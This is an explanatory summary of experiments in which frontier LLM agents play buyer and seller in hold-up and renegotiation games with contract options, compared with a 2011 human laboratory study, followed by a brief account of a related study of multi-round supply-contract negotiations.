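Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) study renegotiation in an experiment in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*. A seller can spend 8 to adapt a product, which raises its value to the buyer from 10 to 22. A contract gives the buyer the option to buy at 15. If the buyer must either use this option or go without the product, it buys only if the product is adapted, so the seller adapts it and earns 7. If the buyer can decline the option and make a new offer, the hold-up problem returns, so in theory the seller won't adapt the product.

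The agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, played 1,440 games under five sets of rules. Sellers adapted in all 288 games with the option that ruled out a new offer, but in none with the renegotiable option. People behaved differently in a 2011 laboratory experiment by Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz, where sellers invested in 67.2% of pairs with a renegotiable option, compared with 41.5% without a contract. Hoppe and Schmitz thought the agreed price influenced what people felt entitled to, even though the buyer could ignore that price.

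When Yao and colleagues lowered the option price so that the buyer would buy even without an adaptation, none of the 48 sellers adapted, so the agents weren't just following a rule that options protect investment. Smaller models were worse at judging what the other side would accept. GPT-5.6 Luna, acting as a buyer who could both invest and set the price, lost an average of 88.9 out of a possible 137.0, mostly by offering far more than the seller required.

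Each game was a single encounter, so a buyer who exploited the seller did not risk losing a later bargain. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studies longer negotiations over a supply contract, in which the buyer has private information about demand. The experiment varies demand, who proposes first and how patient each side is. Yao and colleagues report that the agents agreed in most negotiations but took longer than they would in equilibrium. Equilibrium play already includes delays caused by private information, so the extra time may come from the agents' mistakes about each other.
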